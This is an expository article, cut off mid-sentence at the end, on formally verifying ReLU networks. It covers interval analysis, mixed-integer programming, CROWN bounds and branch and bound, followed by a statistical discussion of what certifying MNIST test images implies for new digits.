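# Verifying neural networks over input distributions with interval analysis and mixed-integer programming

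## What a verifier proves, and how intervals and mixed-integer programs prove it

Neural network verification means proving statements about how a trained neural network behaves. Testing checks a network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and a property, meaning a precise condition on inputs and outputs, and tries to determine by proof whether the property holds for infinitely many inputs at once. Proofs about programs predate modern neural networks. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

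Most proofs about neural networks cover only the inputs close to one chosen input, typically an image from a test set. In use, the network will receive new inputs that nobody has collected yet, which are usually described by a probability distribution. Two of the main tools for proofs around a chosen input are interval analysis, which is fast but often overestimates the range of possible outputs, and mixed-integer programming, which is exact but can be slow. How far they apply to a whole distribution depends on what they compute, and we can show this with a network of two neurons.

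### Networks and properties

A feedforward ReLU network takes a list of numbers $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer first computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds constants. It then applies the ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, to every sum. In symbols, with $h^{(0)} = x$,

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)}).$$

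A neuron's preactivation is the number $z$ that enters its ReLU. The last layer usually has no ReLU. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output.

Weighted sums are linear, and a ReLU is linear as long as its preactivation stays on one side of zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. Nearly everything below uses this fact. The number of regions makes verification hard, because $k$ neurons can be on or off in up to $2^k$ combinations.

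Full correctness is impossible to prove for most networks because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. People verify narrower properties instead. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input not change the decision. Safety properties rule out bad outputs. For example, a collision-avoidance network must not steer an aircraft towards an intruder.

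A property of this kind holds at an input $x$ when a single number, $g(x)$, is positive. If the network should score class 3 above class 5, $g(x)$ is the class 3 output minus the class 5 output. If class 3 should score above all nine other classes, $g(x)$ is the smallest of the nine differences. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute $g(x)$ for any combination of linear conditions on the output joined by "and" and "or".

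### Near one input, everywhere in a region, or with some probability

Three different statements can all pass for "the network satisfies the property". The local statement concerns one chosen input $x_0$ and a small radius $\varepsilon$:

$$g(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image the bound covers every way of shifting each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. When $g$ compares the class chosen at $x_0$ with the other classes, the statement is local robustness.

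The regional statement replaces the little box around $x_0$ by a set $R$ that somebody has described in advance:

$$g(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in R.$$

The probabilistic statement needs a distribution $P$ from which the inputs come, and a threshold $\eta$. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, write it, in essence, as

$$\Pr_{X \sim P}\left[\, g(X) > 0 \,\right] \ge \eta.$$

The probability of the opposite event, $\Pr[g(X) \le 0]$, is the violation probability. A verifier can compute the probability itself, or a range certain to contain it, instead of checking it against a threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) pose the problem as finding such a range in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*.

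A local statement is logically a regional one with a tiny region, and the same software handles both. In practice, they differ in where the region comes from. A box around a test image exists only because somebody collected that image. Certifying ten thousand test images proves ten thousand separate theorems, and what they imply about any other image is a statistical question. Local robustness also makes the output stable but not necessarily correct, as Yang and Rinard stress in their MIT lecture slides, *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, so a network can be provably robust around an image that it mislabels.

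Regional statements need a region that a person can write down. This is easy when the inputs are five physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, but hard when the region should be "all photographs of stop signs". Robustness over the entire input domain is called global robustness.

If the property holds throughout a region that contains every input $P$ can produce, the violation probability is zero. If it fails somewhere in the region, the violation probability could be nearly anything. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the property that the output is never negative. An ordinary verifier finds the counterexample $(1, 0)$, reports that the property fails, and stops. On a grid with step 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 inputs (87.7%) break the property, but the verifier would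 have reported the same result if only one of them had.

Conversely, a violation probability of one in a million does not rule out a violation very close to an input someone cares about.

### Sound, probably sound, complete

A verifier is sound if its proofs are always valid and its counterexamples are always genuine. It is complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time for every question of the kind it handles. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses these definitions, which also apply to probabilistic statements. Wang and Tsiotras define completeness slightly differently, requiring only that a method confirm every true statement. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

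Probably sound methods sit in between. Their results are valid except with a small probability fixed in advance, usually because they rely on random samples. This error probability is easy to confuse with the violation probability. Suppose someone draws 688 independent inputs from $P$ and the property holds for all of them. If the true violation probability were above 1%, the chance of this happening would be less than 0.1%, because $0.99^{688} < 0.001$. So one may conclude with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%. The 1% is a bound on how often the network violates the property, while the 0.1% is a bound on the chance that the procedure gives a false result. A sound method removes this chance of a false result, but the network may still violate the property on some inputs.

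These terms describe algorithms that work with exact real numbers. Actual networks and most verifiers use rounded floating-point numbers, and software has bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of the 13 competing tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. An early-stage tool with a last-minute bug had the most such cases, 955, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Because of rounding, the organisers created a separate category for counterexamples whose outputs missed the constraints by up to $10^{-4}$. A proof from a sound verifier is still far stronger evidence than a clean test run, but it applies to an idealised network and depends on the verifier's code being correct.

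A complete verifier is guaranteed to finish in finite time, but that can still be a long time. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 of them undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the classifiers.

### Interval arithmetic

Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, two hidden neurons and one output:

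$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A person can quickly see that this is the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ ranges over $[0, 1]$, but a verifier has to compute that range from the weights.

Interval arithmetic runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. The input range is $[-1, 1]$. The two preactivations are $x$ and $-x$, and each has the range $[-1, 1]$. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of the result, here $[0, 1]$ for each neuron. The output adds the two neurons, and adding the ends gives

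$$y \in [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2].$$

Weighted sums in larger networks work the same way, except that a negative weight swaps the ends of the interval. Yang and Rinard's example, $-2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3$, is smallest when $x_1$ is at its upper end and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are at their lower ends. Interval analysis takes little more computation than running the network twice.

The interval $[0, 2]$ is correct, since it contains every possible output, but it is twice as wide as the true range. For $y$ to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 for the same input, but the first does so only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. Interval arithmetic keeps one range per neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on the same $x$, so it allows combinations that no input can produce. The first layer's preactivation ranges avoid this error because the coordinates of a box can vary independently.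 The error starts in the second layer and tends to grow with depth.

Suppose the property is $y < 1.5$. It is true, but interval arithmetic cannot confirm it because the computed range reaches up to 2, and cannot refute it either. The method is sound but incomplete.

Splitting the input range at 0 makes the interval bound exact. On $[0, 1]$ the preactivation $-x$ is never positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum lies in $[0, 1]$. On $[-1, 0]$ the first neuron outputs 0 instead, and the sum again lies in $[0, 1]$. The bound can be exact even without a split at 0. With three equal pieces, only the middle one, $[-\tfrac13, \tfrac13]$, contains the kink at 0. Interval arithmetic gives $[0, \tfrac23]$ there, where the true range is $[0, \tfrac13]$, but the three pieces together still give $[0, 1]$. Smaller boxes give smaller errors, and splitting is easy with one input, but halving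 the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

### The same network as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and computers routinely solve even large ones. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. This makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all instances, but the whole-number variables can represent either-or choices, such as whether a ReLU neuron is off or passing its input through.

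Let $z$ be a preactivation with known bounds $l \le z \le u$, where $l < 0 < u$, and let $p$ stand for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Introduce a variable $a$ that may only be 0 or 1. The encoding that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use consists of four inequalities:

$$p \ge 0, \qquad p \ge z, \qquad p \le u\,a, \qquad p \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

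If $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $p$ to 0, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The fourth becomes $p \le z - l$, which holds because $z$ is at least $l$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth together force $p = z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$. The third becomes $p \le u$, which holds because $z$ is at most $u$. In both cases, $p$ equals $\max(0, z)$ exactly.

For the toy network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons. Call the neuron outputs $p$ and $q$ and their binary variables $a$ and $b$. The task is to maximise $p + q$ subject to $-1 \le x \le 1$ and

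$$p \ge 0, \quad p \ge x, \quad p \le a, \quad p \le x + 1 - a,$$
$$q \ge 0, \quad q \ge -x, \quad q \le b, \quad q \le -x + 1 - b.$$

The variable $x$ appears in both rows, a link that interval arithmetic discards. Adding the third inequality of each row gives $p + q \le a + b$. Adding the fourth of each gives $p + q \le 2 - (a + b)$, because $x$ and $-x$ cancel. Whatever $a + b$ is, one of these two limits is at most 1, so $p + q \le 1$. The input $x = 1$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, reaches this bound. The maximum is therefore exactly 1, which proves the property $y < 1.5$.

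The bounds $l$ and $u$ largely determine the running time. They must be valid. Setting $u = 0.5$, for example, would forbid $p$ from exceeding 0.5, so the program would exclude real inputs and the resulting "proof" could be false. Among valid bounds, tighter ones are better. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron is always on, and if $u \le 0$ it is always off. Such neurons are called stable and need no binary variable. For unstable neurons, loose bounds leave the encoding exact but weaken the estimates the solver relies on. With $l = -10$ and $u = 10$ in the toy network, the true maximum is still 1. But solvers temporarily let $a$ and $b$ take fractional values, which here gives an estimate of 10 (at $x = 0$, with $a = b = \tfrac12$ and $p = q = 5$), so the solver has to start trying cases.

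Interval arithmetic usually supplies the first bounds for the mixed-integer program. Tjeng and colleagues compute intervals first and use slower, tighter methods only for neurons that still look unstable. When they computed bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier over the whole space of images instead of the small box being verified, the average number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to 650, and its average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. With good bounds, they could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because a large fraction of those were stable.

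### Linear bounds as a middle way

Linear bound propagation falls between interval analysis, which is fast but loose, and mixed-integer programming, which is exact but slow. For each neuron, it keeps two linear functions of the input, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound, where interval analysis keeps two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version.

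For an unstable neuron with $l \le z \le u$, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU at $l$ and $u$. We get the same line from the mixed-integer encoding if we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 and eliminate it from the two upper inequalities. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ that the verifier can choose. Zhang and colleagues choose $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

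The method then works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer, and the method repeats the substitution until the expression depends only on the input. The upper bound is the largest value of that expression over the input box, which can be found one coordinate at a time.

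On the toy network, the upper lines are $(x + 1)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$, which sum to 1 for every $x$. The lower lines are $x$ and $-x$, which sum to 0. CROWN therefore returns $[0, 1]$, the exact range, without splitting or binary variables. The $x$ terms cancel because CROWN keeps $x$ as a symbol all the way to the output.

That result was lucky, as the wider input range $-1 \le x \le 3$ shows. The true output range is now $[0, 3]$, and the upper lines still give 3. But the slope rule now sets $\alpha = 1$ for the first neuron and $\alpha = 0$ for the second, so the lower bound on $y$ is $x$, which falls to $-1$. Interval arithmetic gives $[0, 4]$ on the same range. CROWN's upper bound is tighter and its lower bound is looser, so a verifier can run both methods and keep the tighter bound at each end. It can also tune the slopes. Two equal values of $\alpha$ would have given a lower bound of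 0 here, and α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In deeper networks even well-chosen slopes can leave a gap, so the method remains incomplete.

It is fast. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, and in 2018 Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The operations are mostly matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics processors.

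### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to decide a question, one can cut the question into pieces and bound each piece separately. Branch and bound makes this systematic. To prove that $g(x) > 0$ throughout a region, the verifier keeps a list of parts, at first only the region itself, and repeats the following:

1. Take a part from the list and compute a lower and an upper bound on $g$ there.
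2. If the lower bound is above 0, the property holds on this part. Drop it.
3. If the upper bound is 0 or less, or some point in the part gives $g(x) \le 0$, report a counterexample and stop.
4. Otherwise split the part and put the pieces back on the list.

If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. Verifiers that follow this outline differ in which part they take next, how they split it, and how they compute the bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) observed that the leading verifiers of the time were all special cases of this scheme, although they came from different research communities. Reluplex, for instance, grew out of logic solvers, but it also relaxes the ReLUs, checks the remaining constraints, and splits a neuron into its two cases when it can make no further progress.

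Mixed-integer solvers work the same way. They compute a bound by solving the linear program in which the binary variables may be fractional, and they split by setting one of those variables to 0 in one piece and to 1 in the other. This fixes a neuron as off in the first piece and on in the second.

A verifier can split the input or split a neuron. Splitting the input means dividing a box into smaller boxes, as at $x = 0$ above. Splitting a neuron means treating $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$ as separate cases. In the toy network the two coincide, because the first neuron switches exactly at $x = 0$. In general, a neuron deep in the network switches along a bent surface in the input space, so the pieces are no longer boxes. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs but inadequate for image networks, where splitting on neurons worked much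 better. Splitting on neurons also gives a simple argument for completeness, because there are finitely many neurons and fixing every unstable one as on or off leaves a linear program. However, the number of cases can be extremely large.

This combination is the state of the art. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools of 2026 again pair linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. For smaller networks α,β-CROWN also calls a mixed-integer solver, with bounds from α-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, mixes similar ingredients, and two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. How much the branching contributes is visible from SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for the winner. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics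 processor, so some of the gap may be hardware.)

### Worst inputs and measured sets

All of these methods check the local and regional statements by optimisation. The property holds throughout $R$ exactly when the smallest value of $g$ on $R$ is positive, and some input in $R$ attains that value. Finding the minimum is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over a polyhedron within any constant factor takes time that grows steeply with the number of inputs. But the search can stop early if it finds a counterexample, because one is enough to disprove the property, however many others there are.

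A violation probability depends on all the counterexamples together:

$$\Pr[g(X) \le 0] = P(V), \qquad V = \{x : g(x) \le 0\}.$$

For the toy network, the maximum of $y$ is 1 whatever the distribution, but the probability that $y$ exceeds 0.9 is one in ten if $x$ is uniform and could be anything from zero to one for other distributions on the same interval. For a ReLU network on a box, $V$ is a union of polytopes (bodies with flat faces), and there may be one for every on-off pattern of the neurons. Each polytope must be both found and measured. *Efficient computation of the volume of a polytope in high-dimensions* (2022) notes that computing the volume of even one polytope exactly is #P-hard. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, while the corresponding #P problem is to count all the solutions. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in #P are much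 harder than those in NP. Marzari and colleagues likewise find that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, while counting the violating inputs on a finite grid is #P-complete.

Loose bounds also affect the two kinds of verifier differently. A verifier that looks for the worst input can discard a part of the input region once a bound rules out violations there, and it can stop at the first violation it finds. A verifier that computes a probability must continue past that violation, and each part it leaves undecided adds that part's full probability to the uncertainty of the answer.

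## MNIST: what certifying a test set says about other digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which form a standard test set. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Good classifiers have long labelled more than 99% of the test images correctly, so most of machine learning has moved on to harder data. Verification researchers still use MNIST because verification is slow. MNIST was also the first dataset for which they calculated exactly how many test images a bounded attack can make a network misclassify.

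### The first exact count

Researchers often measure a classifier's resistance to small malicious changes by attacking it and counting the successes, but a better attack may succeed where these fail. Tjeng and colleagues point to several defences that looked strong when published but that new attacks later defeated. Their paper, first posted in 2017 and published in 2019, replaces the attack with a mixed-integer program. For each test image, the solver searches for an image within $\varepsilon$ of it, with all pixel values between 0 and 1, that the network mislabels. It either finds one (an adversarial example) or proves that none exists.

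Much of the method's speed comes from computing tighter bounds, which take longer to find, only for the neurons that interval arithmetic cannot prove stable. Tjeng and colleagues find these bounds by solving linear programs that maximise or minimise the preactivation subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, with the binary variables allowed to take fractional values. Stable neurons don't need this step, because tighter bounds on them would not change the final program. Similarly, the method drops any output label that cannot win because its highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

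On Tjeng and colleagues' main test network, using linear programs for every neuron would have raised the time spent on bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image. Keeping separate lower and upper bounds mattered far more. Some earlier encodings used a single number $M$ and assumed only that each preactivation lies between $-M$ and $M$. When Tjeng and colleagues did the same, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to well over an hour.

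That network was a convolutional classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained to resist changes of up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per pixel. On average, the bounds left only 121 neurons unstable and ruled out 6.6 of the nine wrong labels. For more than 95% of the test images, the solver finished without splitting any binary variables. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

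The result was an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and a certificate of robustness for all the others. Previously, the figure was only known to lie between 4.11%, the share that a standard gradient-based attack breaks, and 5.82%, the best upper limit from an incomplete verifier. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network mislabels without any interference. The remaining 2.5% or so are images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker could make it mislabel.

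The same paper reports the record-sized network, a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. An average of 1,906 ReLUs were unstable at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network mislabelled 73% of the unaltered test images. Size was also a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. Another MNIST network had the same 4,804-ReLU architecture as Kolter and Wong's but was trained on adversarial examples instead. It had 546 unstable ReLUs on average and took 136 seconds per image, and Tjeng and colleagues could only place its error under attack between 4.21% and 7.21%.

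### How large a network verifiers can handle now

The annual verification competition gives the best picture of current scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 25 sets of problems and eight entrants, one of which withdrew. The 2026 edition had 30 sets and 13 tools. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (trained weights) and 150,528 inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe its 2026 problem set as 18 questions with a total time limit of six hours. Some questions let the attacker change a single pixel, and others every pixel. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, must have settled at least some of the 18 questions, by proof or by counterexample, because it lost fewer points in total than it would have lost by scoring zero on any one set.

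Parameter counts can mislead about how hard a network is to verify. The 2026 competition included networks with 67 and 68 million parameters that had only two and five inputs, and a small input space is much easier to search. A more typical hard case is a residual network with 3.6 million parameters that sorts small photographs into 200 classes. The vision transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters and labelled only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but people selected those questions with today's verifiers in mind, and verifiers cannot yet handle networks with billions of parameters.

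The best certified networks have improved more clearly. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the residual network of Tjeng and colleagues labelled 27% of the test images correctly and was certified on about 22%. One of the classifiers Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition labels 57% correctly and is certified on 35%.

### Why a new digit lies outside every certified box

Kolter and Wong's network has 9,562 certificates, each covering a box that extends 0.1 in every direction from one test image. The certificates apply to a newly written digit only if it falls inside one of these boxes, which requires all 784 of its pixels to be within 0.1 of the corresponding pixels in the same test image.

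This practically never happens. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from every MNIST test image to its closest neighbour, using the same largest-pixel-difference norm. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further from their neighbours. So no test image lies in another's box, and no two boxes touch, since their images would have to be at most 0.2 apart. The distances are large because the norm counts only the pixel that differs most. Two people's sevens may look nearly identical, but if a stroke covers a pixel in one image and just misses it in the other, that pixel alone can put the images almost 1 apart.

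Larger boxes would not solve the problem. The radius would usually have to be well above 0.33 to reach from one test image to the next, and networks that tolerate such changes are bad at reading digits. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture for $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it mislabelled 26% of the unaltered test images, and 49% had an adversarial example. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no classifier can be robust around digits of two different classes, because a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible image and would have to be assigned to both classes.

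One could also run the verifier on each new digit as it arrives, which takes about 3.5 seconds per digit. But without the correct label, this would show only that the network's decision is stable.

### The certified share as an estimate

The certificates do say something about new digits, but only through statistics. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn digit fails, meaning that the network mislabels it or some image within 0.1 of it. If the $n$ test images are independent draws from the same distribution, the number of failures among them has a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. The observed share $\hat p$ therefore has a standard error of about

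$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0438 \times 0.9562}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0020.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives about 4.0% to 4.8%.

The solver did not affect the width of this interval. It checked infinitely many altered versions of each test image, but these all surround a single draw, so they count as one observation. The verifier changes what we learn about each sampled digit, but how well the result carries over to the population still depends on the number of digits sampled. Ordinary testing is enough to estimate how often the network will mislabel new, unaltered digits. The error rate on unaltered test images is 1.89%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 2.2%.

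When there are no failures at all, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly too optimistic. The calculation behind the earlier example of 688 clean draws works better. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

From a perfect score on 10,000 images, one could conclude that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

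The same rule bounds how often a new digit falls inside a certified box. We can split the test set at random into two halves of 5,000, so that each half serves as a sample of new digits for the other half's boxes. No image in either half lies in a box around an image in the other. With 97.5% confidence for each half, its boxes therefore contain at most $\ln 40 / 5{,}000$, or about 0.074%, of new digits. With 95% confidence, all 10,000 boxes together contain less than 0.15%. The true share is probably far smaller, because the closest pair of images is more than three times the radius apart.

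Now suppose the target is one failure in a billion. The $3/n$ rule requires three billion independent digits without a failure. At 3.5 seconds each, the solver would need about 335 years on the eight processors that Tjeng and colleagues used. More machines would shorten this, but somebody would still have to collect and label the digits, and MNIST has only 70,000. A network whose true failure rate exactly meets the target would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have about a three in four chance, the network would need a true failure rate ten times lower than the target.

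### Several boxes in one program

If every extra test image requires a full run of the solver, verifying several boxes together makes it possible to cover more images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's program BaVerLy bounds each box separately up to some intermediate layer and joins the boxes there. It joins them at that stage because a trained network maps different images of the same digit to increasingly similar values as they pass through its layers. Enclosing several input images in one large box fails for most of them because the images are too far apart, and the large box contains many inputs that belong to none of the small ones.

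Suppose that, for box $i$, neuron $j$ in the intermediate layer has a value $h_j$ between $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$. A mixed-integer program can express that the values belong to one of the boxes by giving each box a binary variable $I_i$:

$$\sum_i I_i\, l_{ij} \;\le\; h_j \;\le\; \sum_i I_i\, u_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i I_i = 1, \qquad I_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Exactly one $I_i$ equals 1, and the bounds of that box apply to all the neurons at once. The rest of the network uses the usual encoding. If the solver proves that no permitted values lead to a wrong label, every box in the group is robust.

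If the solver does find such values, the variable that equals 1 identifies the suspect box. The box may still be robust, because the loose bounds at the intermediate layer may allow values that no input in the box produces. BaVerLy therefore checks the box separately with the full method of Tjeng and colleagues, reusing the bounds it already has, so the final answer for every box is exact. It then sets that box's variable to 0 and continues with the others from where the solver stopped.

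Grouping boxes helps only if their images switch on similar sets of neurons, because a neuron that is on for one image and off for another is unstable for the group, which slows the solver. BaVerLy therefore runs each image through the network once, records which neurons are on, and groups images whose records differ in the fewest places. It learns the best group size during the run by tracking how many boxes per second it settles at each size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this made verification 2.3 times faster on average and, in the best case, reduced the time from 24 hours to six.

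That speedup is useful to anyone with a test set to certify, but in the one-in-a-billion example it would only reduce the time from 335 years to about 145. BaVerLy also proves the same theorems as verifying the boxes one by one, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that there is no guarantee for boxes outside the given set.

An earlier method, shared certificates, comes closer to reusing proofs for new inputs. It verifies thousands of boxes around training images, generalises the results at intermediate layers into larger regions, and proves that everything in those regions gets the right label. For a new image, the verifier follows its box through the first few layers and can stop if the result lies inside one of the regions. The method relies on digits lying closer together inside the network than they do as pixels. However, preparing the regions takes hours, the method is incomplete,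 and each new image still needs its own run.

### What breaks the estimate

The binomial interval and the $3/n$ rule both assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network. The extreme violation is a network that has memorised the test set, which would score perfectly and might fail on everything else. Milder violations are common. Suppose that a team trains $k$ networks, tests them all on the same $n$ images, and keeps one that has no failures. The chance that at least one of $k$ bad networks gets through by luck can be up to $k$ times as large as for a single network. Setting $k(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the corrected limit

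$$p \approx \frac{\ln(20k)}{n}.$$

For 20 networks this is about $6/n$, twice the limit for a single network, and for 1,000 networks it is about $10/n$, so the limit grows slowly with the length of a fixed list. But the correction fails if people look at the results, design new networks in response, and test those on the same images, because there is then no fixed list to count. Researchers have worked this way on the MNIST test set for decades, so nominal 95% intervals computed from it are probably too narrow, though it is hard to say by how much.

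The images must also be independent. MNIST contains many digits by each writer, and a network that misclassifies one of a writer's fours is probably more likely to misclassify that writer's other fours. If each writer contributes $m$ digits and failures by the same writer have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 500 writers, 20 digits each and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, and the interval around 4.38% widens to about 3.7% to 5.1%. With no failures and the worst possible correlation, $\rho = 1$, 10,000 digits would count as 500 observations, and the upper limit would be 0.6% instead of 0.03%. For the same reason, adding noisy or rotated copies of the images to a test set adds almost no information.

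The number of images must also be fixed in advance, unless the method corrects for early stopping, as adaptive sampling does. The interval does not apply to digits from another source, such as a different scanner (distribution shift).

### The same recipe with another random seed

The interval from 4.0% to 4.8% describes one network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested whether such a result roughly holds for other networks trained in the same way. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All ten reached about 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per question.

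| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

With 100 images, sampling error at the middle radius is about five points, so it cannot explain a spread of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves of 50 and compared how many each network had certified in each half. The correlation was at least 96.6% at all three radii, so the differences between the networks are real and would mostly persist on new digits. More test images would narrow the interval for each network but would not bring the ten networks closer together.

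The size of the spread may partly reflect the experimental setup. Le and Cao chose radii at which the share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. The networks were not trained for robustness, so these radii are also less than a tenth of the 0.1 that Tjeng and colleagues used. Networks trained for robustness may vary less. The share counts only proofs that finish within five minutes, so some of the variation may come from how easy the networks are to verify.

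On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 31%. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. The evidence seems thin to me for a general conclusion about frost images, because a correlation of 31% among ten networks could reflect anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. The networks also differed much less on this dataset (by about six points at that radius), so noise from samples of 50 matters more.

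A certified percentage applies only to the weights that were verified. After retraining, even with the same code and data, the verifier has to run again. Picking the best of ten seeds is legitimate if the aim is to deploy that one network, but its certified share then has to be computed on fresh test images or adjusted using the correction for $k$ networks.

### The largest safe radius for each image

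The table also shows that the certified share depends strongly on the chosen radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, avoid this choice by finding the largest certified radius for each image. They search a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 using a form of binary search that runs two queries at a time. If the verifier proves robustness at one radius, all smaller radii are safe, and if it finds an adversarial example, all larger ones are unsafe. For MNIST, this took about 12 queries and three and a half processor-hours per training image.

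They did this for 12 MNIST classifiers used in other verification studies, with the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any that a classifier mislabelled. The resulting distributions show that a single radius can mislead, because the more robust of two networks at one radius can be the less robust at another. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

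For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The test also found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. Bosman and colleagues suggest that one could therefore learn a network's robustness on unseen digits from a modest number of images. If the logarithms have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of correctly labelled digits with a safe radius below $r$ would be

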